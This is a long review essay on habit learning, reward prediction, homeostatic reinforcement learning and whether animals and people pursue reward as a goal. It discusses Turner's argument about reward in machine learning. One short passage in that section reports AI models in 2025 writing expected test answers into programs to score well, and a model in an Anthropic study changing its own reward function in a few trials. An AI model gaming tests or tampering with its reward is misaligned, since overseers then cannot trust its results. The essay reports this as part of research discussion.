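But a person who plans with an incorrect model of the task can produce the same mixture. Someone who wrongly believes that A brings luck in either room will choose A again after winning in the green room, just as a model-free learner would. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* reports that participants often form incorrect models, and that analysts could easily mistake such a person for a mixture of planner and model-free learner.

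The balance may also reflect working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, people with greater working memory capacity relied more on planning in the two-step task (r = −0.41 between capacity and the model-free balance, with a confidence interval from −0.63 to −0.19). A person without strong habits could therefore seem habitual because planning was too demanding.

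Even a perfect measure of the balance would not show what people want, because someone planning to get money and someone planning to get the pleasure of winning would both switch to B.

### Habits that store no value

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, returned to the older idea of habit as a link between a stimulus and a response. In their model, an action becomes habitual because the animal repeats it, whether or not it is rewarded. Collingwood (2025), in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, restates their rule for updating habit strength:

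H ← H + α(a − H)

H is the strength of the habit of taking a particular action in a particular situation, and α is the learning rate. The number a is 1 if the animal has just taken that action and 0 if it has taken another. The difference a − H is the action prediction error that Greenstreet and colleagues looked for in the tail of the striatum.

If α is one fifth and H starts at zero, ten presses in a row raise H to about 0.9, just as ten pellets raised the expected value in the earlier example. H rises by the same amount even if the presses earn no pellets. Reward affects the habit only indirectly, through a separate goal-directed controller that learns what each action brings and leads the rat to press in the first place.

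Miller and colleagues' model also has an arbiter, but it doesn't compare uncertainties. It gives the habit more weight when one action has become much more habitual than the others, and less when the choice of action makes a big difference to reward. The measure of that difference is the spread of expected reward across the actions, weighted by how often the animal takes each one. If pressing brings a reward of 1 and everything else brings 0, and the rat presses on a proportion p of occasions, the spread is

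g = √(p(1 − p))

A rat that presses half the time has a g of 0.5. If it presses 90 per cent of the time, g falls to 0.3, and at 99 per cent it falls to 0.1. The lever works as before, but the rat seldom does anything else, so it gives the habit more weight. This resembles Dickinson's explanation of overtraining, in which a practised rat has little chance to see what happens when its rate of pressing changes. *Habits without values* reports that the model also reproduces the effect of reward schedules on how fast habits form.

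### Telling the two kinds of habit apart

An outcome devaluation test can't distinguish model-free values from habit strengths, because neither changes when a rat's pellets become disgusting. The model-free value stays the same because the rat hasn't pressed the lever since then, and the habit strength never depended on the pellets.

Changing the link between action and outcome is more informative. In an omission test, waiting brings more reward than pressing, so a model-free learner should learn to stop pressing. Collingwood explains that Miller and colleagues, following an earlier argument by Dezfouli and Balleine, consider real habits' resistance to such tests a serious problem for the model-free account. But a slow enough model-free learner would also keep pressing for an hour, as Manusky and colleagues' overtrained mice did, so the test requires an independent estimate of how fast the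 animal learns about reward.

A cleaner experiment would set repetition against reward. An experimenter could offer a rat one lever at a time in the same box, letting it press the left lever 400 times, with a pellet after one press in five, and the right lever 100 times, with a pellet after every press. Model-free learning would give the right lever a value of about 1 and the left about 0.2, even though the rat had pressed the left lever four times as often. If the experimenter then devalued the pellets and offered both levers together in extinction, the rat would press the right lever more if its habit were model-free and the left lever more if it were value-free.

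Extinction could also help distinguish the value-free and model-free accounts. Each unrewarded press lowers a model-free value but strengthens a value-free habit, so the habit can weaken only when something else leads the animal to act differently. If the goal-directed controller does this, then disabling it, perhaps by silencing the dorsomedial striatum, should make an overtrained response very slow to extinguish. On the model-free account, the response should extinguish at about the usual rate.

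The two accounts also predict different choices in the two-step task. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* applies a value-free rule to both stages. A person who followed only this rule would tend to repeat their last first-stage choice, and would do so equally after a win or a loss. The supposed sign of model-free learning is more repetition after a win. Value-free habits can't produce this pattern by themselves, but mistaken planning might.

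*Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* also leaves value out of habits, but its habit system learns from the probabilities with which the controlling system would choose each action, rather than from the actions the animal takes. Suppose planning would choose the left lever 70 per cent of the time, but the rat happens to press the right one. The habit in Miller and colleagues' model would move towards the right lever, while the habit in this model would still move towards a 70 per cent preference for the left.

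### Habit and working memory in people

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, tested whether people need model-free learning in a common type of learning task. She reanalysed and modelled seven datasets with a total of 594 participants. In most of them, people saw between two and six pictures in a block and learned by trial and error which of three responses was correct for each picture. People can remember the answers for two pictures, but six are too many for working memory, so any slower kind of learning should be detectable in the six-picture blocks.

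If the slower process is model-free, each "incorrect" should make a person less likely to repeat that response. Every picture had two wrong responses, so for each mistake Collins could check whether the person had previously chosen that response more or less often than the other wrong one. People clearly avoided their earlier mistakes when there were few pictures, but with six pictures this tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that included blocks of that size. In two datasets, people late in learning tended to choose the wrong response they had already chosen more often.

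Models that combined working memory with model-free learning couldn't reproduce this, even when the model-free part ignored negative feedback, because working memory still steered choices away from mistakes. The best model combined a fast, forgetful working memory with a slow process that treated "incorrect" like "correct". That slow process learns which response a person has made to each picture, much like habit in Miller and colleagues' model. A similar model fitted best in the seventh dataset, in which 34 people learned from feedback that was sometimes misleading.

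Neither process could learn such a task properly alone. In simulated choices between two options, the habit process alone performed at chance because it repeated good and bad choices alike. When working memory had half the influence, it led the learner to the better option often enough for the habit process to start favouring that option too. The combination looked much like reinforcement learning, although neither part stored a slowly learned average of past reward. Researchers who fit only a model-free learner to such choices could easily mistake the combination for one.

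Collins's evidence is strong for this kind of task because the pattern of errors contradicts the rival models, so her conclusion doesn't depend only on small differences in how well each model fits. But the "reward" was usually just the information that a response was correct, and people might respond differently to food or pain. The sessions were also far shorter than the training that produces habits in rats, and Collins inferred the habit process from the pattern of choices without testing it by making an outcome unwanted.

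Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) also cast doubt on slow averaging in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*. They analysed the choices of 862 people among four options, each worth between 1 and 100 points, with values that drifted over time. Their best conventional reinforcement learning model, which included a tendency to repeat choices, correctly predicted 60.6 per cent of the choices of people whose data they had not used to fit it. A neural network with a flexible memory predicted 68.3 per cent, and random guessing would have predicted 25 per cent.

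The researchers then replaced the model's equations for updating value with a network, keeping the model's overall structure. This version could use almost any formula for combining an old value with a new reward, but it reached only 60.8 per cent. More successful models needed a richer memory of what had happened, rather than a better formula. In a task of the same design, *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* found that people's choices fitted a rule in which the latest reward from an option replaces its old value.

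The results from these point-scoring tasks are evidence that people remember particular rewards rather than keeping the running average that the usual models assume. People responded to how much they won, so the results don't support the idea of habits that are insensitive to reward. They also don't show that rats lack model-free learning or that dopamine doesn't carry reward prediction errors.

### Reward as a return to balance

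The models so far take the size of each reward as given. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, calculate it from the state of the body. They assume that each variable the body regulates, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a *set point*, or ideal level. *Drive* is a measure of the distance from the set point, and the reward of an outcome is the fall in drive it causes:

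r = D(before) − D(after)

In a simple case, drive is the squared distance from the set point. If the body is 40 units below its set point, a meal of 20 units brings it to 20 below, and the reward is 40² − 20² = 1,600 − 400 = 1,200. If the body is only 10 units below, the same meal takes it to 10 units above, so the reward is 10² − 10² = 0, and a larger meal would be punishing, with a negative reward.

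For animals with more than one need, Keramati and Gutkin define drive so that one need reduces the value of satisfying another. For instance, drive could be the square root of the sum of each need's distance from its set point raised to the fourth power. A rat that is 4 units short of food and not thirsty then gets a reward of 16 − 4 = 12 from a meal of 2 units. If it is also 4 units short of water, the same meal gives a reward of only about 6. This fits evidence that different motivations compete, such as the finding that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

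The theory updates Hull's drive reduction theory with reinforcement learning. Hull had trouble explaining why an animal would act before it had any need. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which a cue came before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the animals learned to counteract the fall when the cue came, and when the cue came without the injection, their temperature rose above normal. In the model, warming up early is worthwhile because it reduces the total future deviation from normal temperature.

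### Why maximising reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises this kind of reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point, provided it *discounts* later rewards. The factor γ in the prediction-error equation applies this discount. With a γ of 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by a tenth.

Imagine a rat that is 10 units below its set point and has two steps in which to get back to it. It could eat at once, wait and then eat, or first use up another 10 units and then eat a larger meal. With squared distance as drive, the totals are:

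| Distance from set point at the start and after each step | Total reward without discounting | Total reward with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 100 | 90 |
| 10, 20, 0 | 100 | 60 |

Without discounting, the rat gains nothing by eating promptly, since it can cancel any punishment for a larger deficit by correcting the deficit later. Only the start and the end affect the total. With discounting, the best path is the one that restores balance soonest. The general result is

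total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

where D₀ is the drive at the start. The rat can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so the only way to increase the total reward is to reduce the total drive. In the last row of the table, the drive after the first step is 400 and after the second it is 0, so the reward is 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 60.

If the theory is right, it is harder to tell what animals pursue, because a rat seeking reward would always take the same path as one trying to keep its body stable.

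### Where reward and need come apart

The proof assumes that the brain correctly predicts how an outcome will affect the body. But an animal learns little from a reward unless it arrives within seconds, and digestion takes longer. Keramati and Gutkin therefore propose that the brain estimates the effect of food and drink from their taste and smell.

They support this with an experiment from 1969. Thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water into the mouth for one group and straight into the stomach for the other. Only the first group learned to peck the yellow key, although water by either route would have relieved their thirst. When water came by both routes, the animals stopped pecking after the same total amount, whatever the mix. In the model, the estimate from taste determines the reward, while the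 real amount of water determines when the animal has had enough. The late dopamine signal that Grove and colleagues recorded, after water had reached the blood, could be one way the brain corrects its estimates.

Saccharin tastes sweet but has no calories. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals seek it because its taste leads the brain to overestimate what it does for the body. The animal follows this estimated reward but gets no closer to its set point. It could still be seeking nourishment and be mistaken about where to find it.

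Keramati and Gutkin treat overeating in a similar way, by adding a bonus, T, to the reward of very tasty food. If drive is the squared distance from the set point, a bonus on a meal of K units has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). A bonus of 400 on meals of 20 units raises it by 10, so the animal keeps eating beyond what it needs. They show that the same equation also describes an animal that gets no bonus but underestimates how much it has already eaten. Overeating alone therefore can't show whether an animal is pursuing pleasure at its body's expense or misjudging its intake.

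The theory also has trouble explaining incentive learning, which rats shouldn't need if their brains can work out what pellets are worth from current hunger. A purely model-free version, which stores a value for each action in each bodily state, doesn't help much. Lopez and colleagues' rats did the tasting that mattered before they had a stored value for pressing, so the tasting couldn't have changed that value.

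Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards with a matching bodily need, so it doesn't yet explain why animals seek company or novelty. They also note that survival is a means to reproduction, and that parents may sacrifice their own stability for their young.

### Separate values for separate needs

A rat that stores a single value for each lever has to relearn the values when it stops being hungry and becomes thirsty. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, avoid this by storing a separate value for each type of reward, such as food and water. Each value learns from its own prediction error. When the animal chooses, it multiplies each value by the current strength of the matching need and adds the results:

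V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

V₁ might be the food the rat expects after pressing a lever and V₂ the water, while m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of its hunger and thirst. Suppose the left lever has a food value of 0.9 and no water value, and the right lever has a water value of 0.8 and no food value. When hunger is 1 and thirst is 0.1, the left lever is worth 0.9 and the right 0.08. If hunger falls to 0.1 and thirst rises to 1, the left lever is worth 0.09 and the right 0.8. The rat switches levers at once, without planning or first trying either lever in its new state.

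The model can reproduce how the rats approached the salt lever as soon as they needed salt. Millidge and colleagues argue that such a basic ability shouldn't depend on elaborate planning in the cortex, since even fruit flies, which have no cortex, adjust their behaviour to their needs. An instant response to a new need is therefore weaker evidence of planning than it first appears.

The model predicts that some dopamine neurons will respond more to one type of reward than to another. In a test they call preliminary, Millidge and colleagues used existing recordings of 19 neurons from one monkey, which saw pictures that predicted either juice or banana. Some neurons responded most to the banana pictures and others to the juice pictures, and the responses also reflected how much the monkey valued each reward. Mamaligas and colleagues found that most dopamine neurons in mice responded to cues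 for both food and water. This is hard to reconcile with a version of the model that has separate neurons for each need, but it could fit a second version, in which each neuron carries a mixture of errors.

Reward Bases has more difficulty explaining choices between outcomes that serve the same need. Rats that have filled up on pellets still work for sucrose, and rats can avoid one of several drinks that differ only in flavour. The model could explain this only with a separate value and adjustable weight for every food and flavour, but Millidge and colleagues intended it for the few types of reward that matter most for survival. It also predicts that actions will respond instantly to a change from hunger to thirst, but Dickinson and Dawson's rats did not respond this way. The model therefore seems to explain cues better than actions, which fits Burton and Balleine's proposal that the two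 get their value by separate routes.

### Goal, means or record

A model-free learner stores a value for each action, based on past rewards. This value doesn't specify what the action will bring, so a rat that picks the lever with the highest value may seem to be pursuing reward without representing the outcome of pressing. Value-free habits don't store these values. The rat's past choices shape the habit, and reward matters only because it influenced those choices. Reward Bases also stores values learned from past rewards, but the animal weights them by its present needs. It can therefore behave as if it had the goal of drinking when its only representation of water is a number for how much to expect.

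A planner uses reward to compare outcomes. A rat that plans this way represents the pellet, uses the reward term to assign it a value, and acts to get the pellet. Homeostatic reinforcement learning explains where that value could come from. But a planner might also represent the reward signal as a result of its actions, and choose the pellet to get the signal.

These two planners would act differently if they learned that a drug makes food taste more nourishing than it is. The drug would increase the estimated reward of every meal without benefiting the body. A planner that aims at the reward signal should seek the drug out, while one that aims at nourishment has no reason to take it and, if it did, should allow for the error when deciding what to eat.

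## Theoretical arguments for and against reward as the goal

A planner that uses reward to rate outcomes usually behaves like one that aims at the reward signal, so theorists have tried to work out by argument which kind mammals are. They disagree partly because they use "reward" to mean different things.

### Genes that specify goals

In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls (2025) defines a reward as anything an animal will work for. He thinks genes directly specify about 100 rewards and punishers, such as a sweet taste, a pleasant touch, pain, and the taste of salt when the body lacks it. Other things, such as the sight of food, become rewards when the animal learns to associate them with a gene-specified reward. In his theory, each gene-specified reward is a goal for action.

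Rolls's main argument is that having genes specify rewards is an efficient way to build an animal. Genes can specify responses instead, as they do when a chick pecks at small grains, but a separate response for every situation would take a lot of genetic information and leave the animal inflexible. If genes specify only that a sweet taste is good, the animal can learn whatever action gets it. Evolution then has to set the strength of each reward so that each is chosen some of the time. Rolls puts rewards on a common scale for this purpose, but he doesn't think the brain converts them into a single currency. So his theory doesn't need a general reward that animals get from both food and water.

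Rolls holds that the reward is the taste of food rather than the relief of hunger. A drop of food in the mouth is a powerful reward, but food placed directly in the stomach is a weak one, and so is a reduction in the activity of hunger neurons. What happens after swallowing still matters, since mice studied by Grove and colleagues learned to prefer a flavour because of what a pump put into their stomachs. Rolls allows for this kind of learning, as when an animal that lacks a vitamin feels better some time after eating a food that contains it and later chooses that food.

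Rolls's definition of reward makes it a truism that animals work for rewards. His account of what these rewards are is more informative, and it is closer to the outcome hypothesis than to the reward-as-goal hypothesis. He thinks the dopamine signal trains habits, which he excludes from his theory of motivation. Unlike a simple outcome theorist, however, he counts sensations among an animal's goals. A rat that drinks saccharin for its sweetness has therefore got what it wanted, and would be mistaken only if it had wanted nourishment.

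Rolls also connects goals to pleasure. He writes that "normally, we want because we like", and points out that people's ratings of how pleasant a food is closely match whether they go on to eat it. He gives less weight to the facial reactions that Berridge uses to measure "liking", because animals still make them when only the brainstem is left to control behaviour. But in Rolls's theory, the same genes make a sweet taste both pleasant and worth working for, so pleasure and wanting would go together even if the animal did not want pleasure itself.

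He makes an exception for human reasoning, which can lead people to goals that don't serve their genes. Someone might decide not to have children, for example, to devote their life to music.

### From natural selection to reward

In *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, a commentary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Ainslie (2024) argues more broadly that reward must guide an animal's behaviour during its life. Natural selection takes generations to correct a behaviour, so the animal needs a faster guide. People's goals can even conflict with reproduction, as when birth control makes their lives better but leaves them with fewer children.

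He applies the same reasoning to addiction. Drugs and ordinary goals compete through the same reward process, so the only way to tell them apart is by how preferences change over time. An addicted person prefers the drug only temporarily. One possible cause is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a reward rises steeply as it gets close:

V = A / (1 + kD)

A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k sets how strongly delay reduces the reward's value. Suppose k is 1 per day, a drug worth 50 will be available in ten days, and the benefit of refusing it is worth 100 but comes three days later. Today the drug is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and refusing is worth 100/14, or about 7.1. When the drug arrives, it is worth 50 and refusing is worth only 25, so the person temporarily prefers the drug. In Ainslie's terms, staying off the drug is the person's goal because the preference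 for it outlasts the temporary one. The woman with the thalamic electrode, who at times wanted to stop, fits this description.

Ainslie's argument rules out reproduction as people's goal, but reward isn't the only alternative. A rat could want pellets because they were rewarding in the past. Past reward would then explain why the rat has this goal, but the goal itself would be pellets. Ainslie writes that patterns of reward shape stable goals, which a supporter of the training hypothesis could accept.

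He also thinks that people can get reward from their own beliefs, such as the belief that a painting they bought is by Matisse. An owner who wanted only that reward would have a good reason not to have the painting checked, but one who wanted a real Matisse would have a reason to check.

### The reward paradox

A video game awards points, which a learning algorithm can receive through a separate channel, but nothing in nature awards points. An animal gets the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace through its ordinary senses, and its brain has to work out how good each one is. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield call this the "reward paradox".

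Rolls would answer that evolution built the values in. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for basic needs such as hunger, but it is harder to see how genes could make a hamburger worth less to a committed vegetarian. They propose that people also learn set points for things like financial security, health and moral worth, in addition to the bodily set points in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. As in that theory, reward is the amount by which an action brings a person closer to a set point.

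For example, a student who has decided to become a lawyer finds passing an exam rewarding because it brings her closer to law school. Juechems and Summerfield think this is also a more realistic account of planning, because she doesn't have to compare the total reward in every possible future before choosing a career.

This seriously challenges the idea that reward is the ultimate goal. If the brain needs a goal before it can calculate reward, the goal must come from something other than reward. But the student might still come to want the feeling of progress for its own sake, and take up easy tasks just to get it.

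The experimental support is limited. In one of Juechems's experiments, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money based on the number of whichever animal they had fewer of, so two lions and six elephants earned two units. Their choices depended on both the imbalance in the zoo and the numbers offered. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how much each choice corrected the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. However, the payment rule made balance the best way to earn money, so a person who cared only about money, or about the pleasure of winning it, would have made the same choices.

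Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that "liking" alone drives some behaviour, such as eating more dessert when already full. They also acknowledge that they don't know how the brain sets goals. The usual explanation is that people choose goals for their reward, but this would be circular if reward measured progress towards a goal. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that some goals are means to simpler ones and that others come from friends or advertising. Rolls's theory could explain where some goals come from, because he includes social approval among the rewards that genes may specify. For example, the student might want to be a lawyer because people she knows admire lawyers.

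### Reward as a cause of goals

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that rewarding a learner does not necessarily make it care about reward. The essay is about machine learning, but its main example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends.

When the person takes a bite of pizza, the taste triggers a reward signal. The brain then works out which recent thoughts and decisions led to it, a step called *credit assignment*, and makes them more likely in similar situations. The person may have thought that it would be fun to see their friends, that the pizza shop was nearby, or that they should take a bite of the slice. None of these thoughts is about reward, so the signal strengthens an interest in friends and pizza. If the person had been thinking about how strongly the pizza would activate their reward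 circuitry, the signal would have strengthened that thought instead. If this happened often enough, the person could come to care about reward for its own sake.

In 2023, Turner added a note that the essay is about model-free *policy-gradient* methods. These adjust a learner's tendency to take each action directly, so it doesn't have to predict and compare outcomes when it chooses. For example, let the probability that a rat presses a lever be p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ), where h is the strength of its tendency to press. After a press that earns reward r, a simple policy-gradient method changes h like this:

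h ← h + αr(1 − p)

If h starts at 0, the rat presses half the time. With α and r both equal to 1, one rewarded press raises h to 0.5 and p to about 0.62. Reward determines how much the rat's tendency to press changes, but the rat doesn't use r, or any prediction of it, when it next decides whether to press.

Turner's conclusion is convincing for a rat like this. Real rats can also plan, as devaluation tests show, and he argues less fully that it applies to learners that plan. He expects similar conclusions to hold for many of them, but accepts that a planner can be designed to maximise reward.

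A model-free method can also train a learner that goes beyond fixed habits. For example, an artificial network might have to choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and the rewarded lever changes from time to time. If the network can remember its recent rewards, training can teach it to switch levers after a few failures. It will then keep up with later changes even if training has stopped. We therefore can't infer how a network chooses just from knowing that a model-free method trained it.

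### The analogy with evolution

One objection to Turner is that training favours learners that get a lot of reward, so it should produce learners that want reward. He replies that evolution favoured animals that passed on their genes without producing animals that aim to do so. Selection for a result doesn't have to create a desire for it. Selection also favours whatever goes with the result. If an animal gets reward only when it reaches food, and the food is always red, then selection for reward is equally selection for reaching food and for reaching red things.

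Turner and Ainslie start from the same fact, that people don't pursue genetic fitness, and draw opposite conclusions about reward. The analogy shows that selection for reward doesn't prove a desire for it. But it has weaknesses as evidence about what animals want. Our ancestors had no idea of genetic fitness, so they couldn't have aimed at it, whereas an animal that feels pleasure could aim at pleasure. The reward signal can also change behaviour many times in one life. When reward comes without nourishment, as it does with saccharin, learning favours whatever brings the reward.

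### Why people don't all seek direct stimulation

*Wireheading* means stimulating one's own reward system directly, with drugs or electrodes. If people want the reward signal above all, it is puzzling that most of them don't try to do this. Turner suggests that they refuse because they can predict how it would change them. For example, someone who loves dogs can see that a powerful drug might make them stop caring about dogs, and they don't want that future because they care about dogs now.

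Turner also considers theorems which guarantee that some learning algorithms will find the behaviour with the most reward, provided the learner explores everything, including actions that might kill it. Such a learner would eventually travel across the world for cocaine if cocaine were rewarding enough. But real animals don't explore everything, and a person can choose never to try cocaine.

This explanation doesn't apply to Olds's rats, which couldn't foresee what the electrode would do. Turner similarly argues that children can't protect their values from cocaine until they understand its effects.

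However, a person who wanted as much reward as possible over a lifetime might also refuse drugs, because drugs can ruin health and lose their effect. Refusing a real drug is therefore weak evidence against reward as the goal. The choice would be better evidence if the stimulation were safe, permanent and did not weaken over time.

### Turner's concessions

Turner accepts that some people strongly value reward for its own sake and that many value it a little. In a footnote, he guesses that most people, unless very hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. His guess is awkward for him because he defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably makes this kind of choice. He doesn't think pleasure and reward prediction error are the same thing, so the guess supports pleasure as a goal more than it supports the dopamine signal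 as a goal. People also eat pizza largely for enjoyment, and someone who would give up the pizza might not give up a friend's recovery from illness for the pleasure of believing that the friend had recovered.

In 2025, Turner added that he had overlooked that language models learn from large amounts of text before anyone trains them with reward. They may therefore already be able to think about reward, and the training could strengthen those thoughts. In a follow-up essay, he withdrew his earlier argument that a learner is unlikely to make reward its main goal because it doesn't know about reward early in training. He thinks the argument still seems to apply to people, who value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But a child can know that something feels good without knowing about dopamine, so the argument counts against the reward signal as a goal but not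 against pleasure.

Turner reports that AI models in 2025 often found unintended ways to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. He points out that this doesn't show they wanted the reward signal itself. When the AI company Anthropic tried to lead a model gradually towards changing its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

### The reply that people plan

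The most direct reply to Turner is that people plan, especially when a decision is important. A planner chooses the option with the highest predicted reward, so better predictions should help it maximize reward more reliably. On this view, people pursue reward but do it badly, because they imagine only a few striking consequences of each option and roughly estimate how rewarding those would be.

This could explain choices that seem to sacrifice reward. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences they liked, none of them real. People often say they would refuse to enter it. According to the reply, they refuse because they vividly imagine the suffering of the family left behind, and this outweighs all the pleasant experiences they would have in the machine, whereas a better planner would enter.

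This explanation can fit almost any choice. Balleine's well-fed rats kept pressing for pellets until they had eaten them when not hungry. Burton and Balleine attribute this to a missing emotional experience, but someone who thinks the rats were pursuing reward could say they wrongly predicted how rewarding the pellets would be. If every failure to get the most reward counts as a bad prediction, no choice can be evidence against the theory.

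The reply implies that people who are better at planning should pursue their own reward more single-mindedly. Yet many very capable people knowingly give up pleasure for something they care about more, and it isn't clear that they are making a mistake. The reply's defenders acknowledge that they know of no neuroscience that tests it directly.

### Choosing by predicted reward and wanting reward

Planning with reward can mean two things. A person might imagine the result of each action and choose the action whose result seems best to them now, using values that past rewards helped to form. Or they might predict how much reward each action will bring and choose the one that brings the most.

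Suppose a parent has a sick child. The parent can fetch medicine or take a pill that creates a blissful but false belief that the child is well. The numbers below are invented:

| Option | How good the imagined result seems now | Reward expected afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the medicine | 8 | 8 |
| Take the pill | −5 | 10 |

A parent who uses the first column fetches the medicine, and one who uses the second takes the pill. Past rewards may have shaped both columns, and the two columns would usually favour the same option in everyday decisions. But only the second parent has reward as a goal. Turner's explanation of why people avoid wireheading assumes that they use the first column, while the reply based on planning assumes that they use the second. We can't infer which column people use from evidence that they plan.

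Experience can also make the two kinds of planner harder to tell apart. If the first parent took the pill once, the reward might strengthen the tendency to take it, or make taking it seem better the next time. Repeated drug use therefore can't show which kind of planner a person was originally. Their first choice is better evidence, provided they understood what the pill does. Experimenters can't test rats this way because they can't explain the pill to them.

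## Laboratory tests of habit in people

Devaluation is much easier with people than with rats, because experimenters can tell people that an outcome has lost its value. Telling them may also make habits harder to find, because it will probably make them think about what to do next. Psychologists have repeatedly tried to produce habits in people by overtraining, as they do in rats, and have mostly failed.

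### Devaluing an outcome for a person

Experiments on people follow the same steps as those on animals, but experimenters have more ways to devalue an outcome. Some devalue a snack by letting people eat it until they want no more. Others have people press a pedal to prevent a shock to the wrist, then disconnect the electrode so that pressing is pointless. The quickest method is to tell people that a certain coin or picture no longer earns points.

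*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that Tricomi and colleagues published in 2009. Abstract images on a screen showed people which key could earn M&Ms and which could earn Fritos, a corn snack. While an image was on the screen, a reward became available about every ten seconds. One group of 16 people trained for one day and another of 15 for three days. Everyone then filled up on one of the snacks. In the test, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing, as overtrained rats do.

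Tricomi and colleagues ran the experiment in a brain scanner. As training went on, activity increased in the posterior putamen, the human counterpart of the rat's dorsolateral striatum.

### Five failures

By 2018 this was still the only published experiment to show that more training produced habits in people. De Wit and colleagues then reported five attempts to show this effect, the last two closely copying Tricomi's procedure. Sixteen people would have been enough to detect an effect as large as the one Tricomi's group found, but small experiments often exaggerate effects, so de Wit's team used much larger groups.

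The last column of the table gives a Bayes factor, which compares how well two explanations predict the data. Values above 1 favour the explanation that training made no difference to the effect of devaluation, and values below 1 favour the explanation that it did.

| People | Outcome | Training compared | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Avoiding a shock | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 1.8 |
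| 72 | Avoiding a loud noise | 4, 48 or 96 trials per image | 0.7 |
| 43 | Coins, with cinema vouchers for the top scorers | 32 or 160 trials per image | 4.0 |
| 64 | M&Ms and Fritos | 1 or 3 days (about 1,900 or 8,600 presses) | 4.0 |
| 51 | M&Ms and popcorn | 1 or 3 days (about 2,100 or 11,400 presses) | 3.7 |

In all five experiments, people responded less for the devalued outcome. In the shock experiment, responses to the signal for the disconnected electrode fell by 74 per cent, and responses to the other signal fell by 2 per cent. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training (p = 0.06). But the group with 96 trials per image was no less sensitive to devaluation than the group with four, so the result doesn't look like a habit that grows with practice.

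People in the two snack experiments still pressed quite often for the food they had filled up on. That could be habit, but they did so about equally after one day of training and after three.

### Whether the snack had really lost its value

Groups led by Pool and by Gera also repeated Tricomi's experiment and found no effect of longer training. Gera's group used a scanner, so the stress of lying in one probably doesn't explain the original result. Both groups noticed that most people hardly changed their pressing after devaluation, however long they had trained. They concluded that the task produces habits within a single day.

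In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer the simpler explanation that many of these people still wanted the snack. They knew they wouldn't have to eat what they earned, and they could save it for later. Some may have stopped eating before they were full because they didn't want to look greedy. Others may have pressed because they were bored.

To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that earned real money. They trained 55 students for one day and 52 for three days, then announced a crisis in which one of the two pictures would cost them money. The length of training again made no significant difference to the average effect of devaluation (p = 0.17). But this time a statistical analysis placed 71 of the 107 students in a group that clearly adjusted their pressing. The other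 36 adjusted less, and 24 of them had trained for one day and 12 for three. If one day had been enough to form a habit, three days should not have made people more flexible.

The students who adjusted least also tended to dislike the devalued picture less (a correlation of 0.32). Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed data from Pool's group (0.20) and Gera's group (0.28). These correlations are weak, so incomplete devaluation probably explains only some of the persistent pressing. The experiment also had no comparison group that worked for snacks, and a warning about losing money may make people think more carefully than a full stomach does.

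The method of sorting people into groups also caused errors. Some students never pressed for the devalued picture in the test but still counted as insensitive, because they had pressed so little during training that their rate could hardly fall.

### Making the response counterproductive

Contingency tests avoid the problem of incomplete devaluation because the outcome stays as attractive as before. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) trained students to press keys when shapes appeared on a screen. In any second, pressing had a 60 per cent chance of earning coins and not pressing earned nothing. Over three days, one shape appeared about four times as often as another. In the test, pressing still had a 60 per cent chance of earning coins, but not pressing had a 90 per cent chance, so the best strategy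 was to stop pressing.

In the largest of three experiments, with 147 students, the share of seconds in which people pressed fell from 91 to 40 per cent for the well-practised shape and from 91 to 38 per cent for the other shape. Two smaller experiments, with 50 and 57 students, also found no effect of extra practice. The first had shown a possible effect when only each person's first test was counted (p = 0.06), but this did not recur in the largest experiment.

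The people who kept pressing in the test tended to be those who still believed that pressing produced coins, so many of them were probably mistaken about the task rather than acting out of habit.

### Giving people less time

People may form habits in these experiments but overrule them when they have time to think. If so, rushing them should reveal the habits. In 2019, Hardwick and colleagues had people learn the correct responses to four stimuli, either in one session or over four days. They then changed the correct response for two of the stimuli and controlled how long people had to prepare. With 300 to 600 milliseconds, people who had practised for four days gave the old response more often than people who had practised for one session, but this difference disappeared when they had more time.

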